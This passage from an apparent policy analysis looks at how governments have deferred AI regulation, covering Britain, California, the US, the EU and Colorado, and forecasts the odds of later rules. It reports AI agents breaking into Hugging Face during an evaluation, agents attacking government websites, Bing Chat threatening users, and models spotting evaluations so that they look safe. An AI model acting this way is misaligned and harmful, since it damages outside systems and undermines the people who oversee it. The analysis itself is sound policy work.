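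California's wait was short and productive by the standards of the older cases. It produced a written review, and the same legislator pursued the subject throughout. The state still won agreement by dropping the provisions that companies had opposed most strongly. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. The year gave legislators better information, but it is hard to tell how much the evidence weakened the second bill and how much the veto did.

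### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has put off binding federal rules while trying to stop the states from writing their own. The federal deferral began on 23 January 2025, when Trump signed an order describing Biden's AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to broadband funding, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. It never became law, so it is not a deferral. Opponents objected that it would have blocked state protections for children and artists without replacing them. It would also have removed the pressure that conflicting state laws put on Congress to act, as Section 230 did for websites.

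On 11 December 2025, President Trump tried another route, an executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States that kept those laws risked losing some broadband money. He also asked officials to draft a single national standard for Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so much depended on judges and Congress.

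The administration then took a more interventionist approach to the most capable models. In June 2026 another order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice.

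Using existing powers was again faster than passing a new law. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the procedures that slow other agencies, including public comment and ordinary court review, so the Commerce Department could act without publishing a general standard. As a result, other companies cannot know what would lead to the same treatment, and the public cannot check whether the decision was sound. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

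In October the White House and several leading companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In a Cato Institute comment, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards an industry standard and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. The AI companies have more reason than the spaceflight companies had to move quickly on voluntary standards, because the Commerce Department has shown that it can remove a model from the market.

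Neither the framework nor the Joint Commitment counts as a reopening, because neither proposes a binding rule. The withdrawal order was binding, but it does not count either, because it applied to one company's models and created no general duty. If it did, the return would have taken 1.4 years.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have to start again, since unfinished bills lapse. The 99 to 1 vote suggests senators will not override state laws without offering something in return. The most plausible bargain is a federal safety law that replaces state rules, because companies want one set of rules and supporters of regulation want a national one. It would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, as the failed crypto bill did. If the two sides cannot agree on how strict it should be, states will keep legislating and federal officials will keep acting case by case.

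### Europe and Colorado postpone laws they had passed

The EU and Colorado adopted AI laws early and then delayed them. The FDA's postponement of its e-cigarette deadline is the closest match among the older cases.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They require risk management, good data, records and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Legislators agreed, and the change took effect in the summer of 2026. The rules will now apply to uses like these from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. They will apply to AI inside products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

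Other parts went ahead. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 changes did not alter them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce risks to Europe as a whole, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

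The EU went ahead with rules for the newest technology but delayed rules for familiar uses. One explanation is that the duties for the most capable models fall on a small number of companies, which had a code of practice to follow by July 2025, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers that had no finished standard. Stern found that the lack of a standard slows the approval of medical devices, which suggests the same difficulty.

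The European delay also has a safeguard that Congress left out of the spaceflight ban. The rules apply automatically when the delay ends, and opponents would have to pass another EU law to stop them. The 2026 change shows that this is possible, so the safeguard only makes further delay harder.

Colorado deferred its AI Act and then replaced it before it took effect. The act, signed in May 2024 and due to start on 1 February 2026, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

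In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and Mills reports that enforcement was suspended. On 14 May the state repealed the act and replaced it (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the replacement narrower but still significant for the systems it covers. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after the governor signed the original.

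Companies have asked for still more time. The state's attorney general offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the state and gives companies no basis for planning. The Chamber wants the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. Failing that, it wants a grace period or staged dates. Critics usually complain that enforcement discretion lets companies escape the law, but here companies object to it because the attorney general could change course at any time.

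### The five AI cases

| Case | Start of the wait and stated reason | Default while waiting | Trigger | Years to reopening | Years to return | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, frontier AI | 29 March 2023; early laws would burden business | Allowed under general law | Incidents with AI agents | 3.6 | Open; at least 3.6 | Open; narrow clause on suppliers to essential services |
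| California, frontier AI | 29 September 2024; more evidence and a better target needed | Allowed | Expert report and a persistent sponsor | 0.7 | 1.0 | Returned, with weaker duties |
| United States, frontier AI | 23 January 2025; rules were a barrier to innovation | Allowed, subject to export controls | None for a general rule | None | Open; at least 1.8 | Open; voluntary commitments |
| European Union, high-risk uses | Summer 2026; standards not ready | Allowed without the new duties | Dates in the law | None needed | Open; about 0.3 so far | Open; duties start in December 2027 |
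| Colorado, automated decisions | August 2025; time to revise the law | Allowed under ordinary discrimination law | Legal deadline and xAI's lawsuit | 0.7 | 0.7 | Returned narrowly; starts January 2027 |

Lawmakers returned to deferred rules twice in about 7.4 years of combined waiting, a yearly rate of 27 percent, compared with 4.5 percent in the eleven older cases. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because with only two returns the true rate could be anywhere from 3 percent to nearly 100 percent. Colorado had also already written a law and had a deadline to act, which made a return much easier. In both states, the later rules did less than the ones first passed.

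### After the break-in at Hugging Face

METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Breese links the growing pressure for a British law to reports of other agents attacking government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada.

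In July, more than a thousand people at AI companies also called for some way to control the pace of development, Constantin reports. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He warned that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take control of much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that companies should take enough time to make models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so.

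Amodei also asked Washington for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could coordinate on safety. The older cases offer no close parallel, because crypto and drone companies asked for rules that would let them do more business, while Amodei wanted the industry to move more slowly. A waiver would let companies slow down together, but a company that preferred to go faster could refuse unless the law also limited the industry's pace.

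Constantin points out that the EU already required much of what Amodei proposed, which Amodei did not mention. The EU duties had applied for almost a year when the break-in happened, but they did not prevent it. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, after the break-in.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). SB 1047 would have given developers a duty of reasonable care that the state could enforce directly, though the break-in probably did too little damage to count as a critical harm under the bill. Without that duty, the state has to rely on other laws, much as parents suing social media companies had to find claims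 that Section 230 did not bar. A judgment could set a standard of care for developers, but it would come years after the attack.

These reactions only partly fit the crisis pattern. Visible harm put AI back on the agenda within weeks, and the fastest responses used means already available: a cyber security bill in Britain, a lawsuit in California and a voluntary agreement in Washington. By early December, five months after the break-in, no government had adopted a new general law on frontier AI in response. Five months is too soon to call this a failure, since Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act after AIG's rescue.

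The break-in was closer to a near miss than to AIG's collapse, and regulators and lawmakers have responded to near misses in opposite ways. Congress barred new swaps rules after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, but the SEC acted quickly after the flash crash because a remedy already existed. For AI, incident reporting is the closest to a ready-made remedy, since California and the EU already require it and Britain is considering it. There are no tested rules to copy for stopping a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. By December, Britain's business secretary had ruled out even compulsory testing.

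## Whether the record carries over to frontier AI

Regulators returned to the eleven older deferrals at a rate of about 4.5 percent a year. That rate helps forecast AI rules only if frontier AI resembles websites, swaps, laboratory tests and drones in the ways that matter. In the AI debate, supporters of waiting cite the printing press and comic books as precedents, while supporters of early rules cite tobacco and fossil fuels.

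### The argument from past panics

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) writes that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church at first praised the printing press as a "divine art". Once Protestants were using it too, the Church required approval for new books and kept an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and punished offenders with fines, prison and mutilation. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime. The Senate held hearings, and publishers headed off federal regulation by adopting a code that restricted their stories for decades.

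Dickinson doubts that legislators can do much better today. They lack the detailed, fast-changing knowledge they need, and the largest companies have the most influence over the laws. Small companies then struggle to comply. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Outdated rules also tend to survive because revising them is slow and legally risky for agencies.

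Dickinson would rely instead on the common law, the general principles that judges develop case by case. Negligence, fraud, defamation and product liability do not depend on the technology involved, so courts can apply them to AI without new legislation. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) add that lawsuits reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted. They believe that lawmakers err far more often by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that a bad statute is hard to repeal once businesses have adapted to it. Their example is a California fire-safety rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread the use of flame retardants whose harm to health was recognized only later.

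The economist John Cochrane goes further, arguing that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*. He expects free competition in civil society, the media and academia to correct AI's ill effects, as it did after earlier technological revolutions. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who reprinted the conclusion of Cochrane's essay in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, was "somewhat more worried" than Cochrane.

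The older cases of deferred regulation support Dickinson's position more than they first appear to. Section 230 and the swaps act of 2000 overrode general law, against Dickinson's advice, and some of the worst results of waiting came from those overrides.

The historical examples are weaker evidence. Censors of books and comics feared ideas, whereas most frontier AI rules concern cyberattacks, weapons and systems that escape control. Dickinson also picked fears that look foolish in hindsight. Hansen and Tickner could seldom confirm that an alleged false alarm really was one. Cochrane argues that nobody can foresee a technology's effects, but this is equally a reason not to be confident that competition will correct them.

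### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Demands for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how industries promoted biased research and stressed uncertainty to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They argue that the evidence on AI is skewed too, because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. A clean record can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

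Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, for example by restricting the release of dangerous models, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting requirement, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

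Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the review that Governor Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, build their argument on three histories:

- Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly stressing doubt. Strong evidence of a link to lung cancer existed by the 1950s, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet.
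- ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative.
- Designers built the internet for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread to 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Prosecutors convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that opportunities to act early do not last, that companies should have to publish safety information, and that outsiders should check it. They don't assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and they note that many AI companies have published safety plans.

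The tobacco and oil cases are strong evidence that an industry can hide what it knows. They are weaker evidence about regulators who wait in good faith, and they leave out dangers that research failed to confirm, such as the supposed link between silicone implants and immune disease. The internet case is the weakest, since nobody has shown that a security rule written in the 1970s would have worked, and it might have slowed the network's growth. Taken alone, Dickinson's cases support almost never regulating early and the Californian cases support almost always doing so, so the choice between them depends on which features AI shares with each.

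### Choosing a comparison by its features

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Its criteria include whether the technology is dangerous, how hard it is to develop, and whether it needs physical materials that governments can control. Nuclear weapons are dangerous and expensive, and they depend on fissile material, which governments could monitor. Encryption is mostly knowledge and software, and American export controls failed to contain it. The controls also created a conflict between national security and the interests of American companies.

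Vermeer uses different analogies for different kinds of AI. Systems that pose serious risks and need large amounts of controllable hardware could be regulated like nuclear technology, while low-risk systems could be regulated like the internet. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests the example of genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on limits for their own work.

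A frontier model may change category on this test over time. Training one takes a lot of computing hardware, which governments can track. Once someone publishes a model of similar ability, that model is just a file, as hard to control as encryption software. Any rule that depends on controlling developers must therefore take effect before the ability spreads.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), likened AI to electricity and the internet. They now say that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will set the pace of change. Drug trials, for instance, will take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. They expect capable models to stay widely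 available, so they would rely less on controlling developers and more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents.

That argument supports patience about harms that depend on adoption. Schools and employers need years to reorganise around a new tool, so regulators have time to watch. The argument is weaker for attackers, who do not need an institution's permission. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did damage even though no one there had adopted them.

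### Speed, reversibility and evidence

AI changes faster than agencies write rules. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. American agencies take an average of 2.4 years to make rules with large economic effects, and in that time training power would grow about 28-fold. In mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues also reported broad agreement that models could not carry out programming projects lasting several days. The break-in at Hugging Face happened thirteen months later. This speed weakens the case for detailed technical rules, which soon become outdated, and Dickinson and Frazier rightly criticise fixed computing thresholds for this reason. It also weakens the case for passive waiting, because the pacing problem is more severe for AI than it was for telephones.

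The Arrow and Fisher model implies that the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act early. Nobody can recall a published model or undo a mass-casualty attack, whereas the government recovered its money from AIG and Craigslist could have reopened its personal advertisements. Experts disagree about how likely such irreversible harms are, and Bommasani and colleagues report estimates of their timing that range from months to decades away. The case for early rules is much weaker for ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring tool, because courts can award damages and companies can fix the product.

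AI companies hold most of the evidence, as tobacco companies did. Dickinson and Frazier would expect lawsuits to bring it out, and lawsuits eventually did so with tobacco. But the four largest American manufacturers did not settle with the states until 1998, more than forty years after the main studies of smoking's harms. Regulators start from a better position with AI than they did with tobacco, swaps or laboratory tests, because California and the EU already require some disclosure and Britain has an expert institute. This favours early reporting duties more than early bans.

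### Firms, existing powers and foreign rivals

Few companies build frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues listed examples from eight companies in March 2025, three of them Chinese. Rules should be easier to write and enforce for a small industry, as the FDA's success with consumer genetic tests suggests. Lobbying is also easier, since a few rich companies can readily organise. Dickinson's warning about incumbents applies here, and a rule can partly address it by exempting small developers, as California's SB 53 does.

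General liability law already covers much ordinary harm, which reduces the need for a new statute. An agency with broad powers can also act quickly, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. But liability works best after an injury, against a company that can pay for it. In the Morris case, for example, punishing one person did nothing to repair the network.

International competition encourages governments to delay regulation. Vermeer suggests that a race between countries could be the greatest source of risk from AI, yet each government fears falling behind if it regulates alone. American officials made the same argument against regulating swaps in 1998. This fear does not always prevent regulation, since China adopted binding rules on generative AI before the United States or the EU did, but it has already helped persuade British ministers not to legislate. It also makes governments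 that wait less likely to regulate later, even when the danger is plain.

### A forecast for a rule deferred today

Suppose a government decides in December 2026 to postpone a general law on frontier AI. The table starts from the return rate in the older cases, and each later row adds one adjustment to the row above it. The chances come from the same formula as before.

| Step | Returns | Years waited | Yearly rate | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
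|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with all returns in the eleven older cases | 8 | 177.6 | 4.5% | 13% | 36% |
| Count only rules that tightened control and still stand | 5 | 180.7 | 2.8% | 8% | 24% |
| Add the British, Californian and federal US deferrals on frontier AI | 6 | 187.1 | 3.2% | 9% | 27% |
| Give the older cases a quarter of their weight | 2.25 | 51.6 | 4.4% | 12% | 35% |
| Double the rate for the differences between AI and older technologies | | | 8.7% | 23% | 58% |

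The second row fits frontier AI better than the first because the law mostly allows AI while governments wait. The third row leaves out Colorado and the EU's high-risk rules, which concern ordinary uses of AI. The fourth row gives four years of an older case the same weight as one year of an AI case, because politicians now face the same companies and arguments as they did in the AI cases.

Doubling the rate is a judgement, but the crisis record gives it some support. The eight earlier episodes suggest that visible harm brings an even chance of a rule within ten years. That is a yearly rate of 6.9 percent, about two and a half times the 2.8 percent in the second row. AI has now had visible incidents, and lawmakers can copy reporting rules from California and the EU. International competition is a reason to expect a smaller increase, so the table uses a factor of two.

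Recent politics also points toward more regulation. In July 2026 a group of economists and technology executives asked for a new approach to AI regulation (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*). Polls show that the public wants more oversight (Hoover Institution, *The Regulatory State(s)*), and AI leaders have asked Congress and the White House to step in. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules, including an emergency shutdown requirement of the kind he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also seeks independent safety audits (Cirrone 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). Both ideas were in SB 1047, so the incidents of 2026 may bring back what California gave up to pass SB 53.

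The forecast should be lower for Washington over the next two years. Many members of the new Congress want strict AI rules, but any bill must get past a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. The forecast should also be lower for Britain while ministers rule out a law. An American state with a determined sponsor probably has better odds than the table shows.

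The remaining uncertainty is large:

- Without the doubling, the chances are 12 percent within three years and 35 percent within ten.
- With the doubling but the older cases at full weight, they are 18 and 47 percent. With the older cases at a tenth of their weight, they are 31 and 71 percent.
- Without California, the only one of the three AI cases with a return, they fall to 14 and 39 percent.
- With so few returns, chance alone could put the true yearly rate anywhere from about 1 to about 30 percent.

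A new law within three years seems unlikely but quite possible, and one within ten years seems somewhat more likely than not. In the earlier example of a rule that costs 10, a 58 percent chance of a return makes waiting the better choice for harms of up to about 51. If a return must come within three years to be in time, the chance falls to 23 percent and the limit to about 38. The speed of AI therefore makes waiting riskier, even though it also makes a return more likely.

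### Reporting duties while the main rule waits

A government can postpone restrictions and still require information. Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

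The older cases, such as swaps and laboratory tests, support reporting duties mainly by showing what happens without them. Reporting also helps courts, which should appeal to Dickinson. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers when the record could be used against them at trial. A legal duty to document risks removes the incentive to leave them unrecorded, and courts could then compare developers' precautions.

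Dickinson and Frazier fairly object that if a government cannot evaluate what companies submit, reporting adds paperwork without improving understanding. They cite American environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, even though auditors found little information on their costs and benefits. Governments that require reports therefore need expert staff to read them.

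The weak federal warning label required on cigarette packets from 1966 blocked stronger state rules, such as one proposed in South Dakota that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. A federal reporting law for AI could similarly block stronger state safety rules.

### Rules that start when a test gives a result

Legislators can write a rule now that takes effect only when models reach a measured level of ability. Companies already use such triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without waiting for proof of danger, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons.

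Legal triggers have a mixed record. Trading halts like those the SEC ordered after the flash crash begin automatically. The spaceflight triggers produced no rule, because the FAA did not have to act after a serious accident and its measures of industry readiness were too vague. A trigger is therefore most useful if the result is clear and the duty begins without another decision.

AI tests do not yet fully meet that standard. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Dickinson and Frazier propose a related device, the sunrise clause, which delays a law until regulators have the staff and measurements to enforce it. Late standards can then delay the legal duties too, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules. A backstop date would prevent missing standards from postponing a law forever.

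### End dates and scheduled reviews

Dickinson and Frazier favour sunset clauses because these clauses force lawmakers to vote on whether a rule has worked before renewing it. Congress's record suggests that politics often matters more than results. Of sixteen surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire, Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006. The 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Expiry helps whichever side prefers no rule, which for AI would usually be the companies.

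End dates on deferrals have a worse record, as the bans on spaceflight safety rules and internet taxes show. They would work better if a basic rule took effect when the deferral ended, as with the EU's duties for high-risk AI.

Planned adaptation requires less work from legislators because an agency does the reviewing, but McCray and colleagues found few American programmes that had done it. The best example, the EPA's air pollution reviews, has a five-year interval, which would be far too long for AI. At the recent rate of growth, leading models would be trained with about a thousand times more computing power by the next review. A yearly review would fit better, backed by a right to sue like the one that kept the EPA's reviews going.

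### A temporary halt with experiments

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, blames long delays on American law, which requires agencies to answer public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and defend their rules in court. This is difficult when a technology is new, so agencies postpone the rule and the technology becomes entrenched, partly because users grow attached to it. Wansley notes that restricting mobile phones would have been far easier if research had linked them to cancer in the early 1990s than if it did so today.

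Wansley proposes that Congress let agencies temporarily restrict a new technology while they run randomised experiments on it. The agency would first have to show that a significant risk was plausible, meaning consistent with existing science, but would not need a study proving harm. It would then design the experiments with the affected companies and, if necessary, limit the technology's use outside the experiments. Courts would check that the risk was plausible and that the restrictions were limited in time and scope. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to start writing a permanent rule or lift the restrictions.

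No American agency has used this full design, but agencies have tried parts of it. The FDA's failed attempt to stop e-cigarettes at the border shows that an agency needs clear authority for a halt. The FAA's bans on commercial drones and supersonic flight had no built-in end date, so the agency could keep them without learning enough to replace them. Wansley's deadline is meant to prevent this.

The closest success came from scientists, who in the 1970s voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. Vermeer reports that university and industry laboratories everywhere observed the halt. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume the work under specific restrictions. Later gene editing was harder to control. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes,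 despite his country's rules, and received a three-year prison sentence. Scientists then disagreed about whether a new moratorium would help.

Frontier AI looks more like the later case, because companies have billions of dollars at stake and rivals in other countries. Randomised trials could still work for AI tutors, companion chatbots or hiring software, where researchers can compare users of a product with non-users. Wansley accepts that such experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks. For the most dangerous abilities, evidence gathered during a temporary halt would have to come from laboratory tests and trials in closed computer networks. The July break-in began in such an evaluation, so outsiders would need to check the isolation before any test started.
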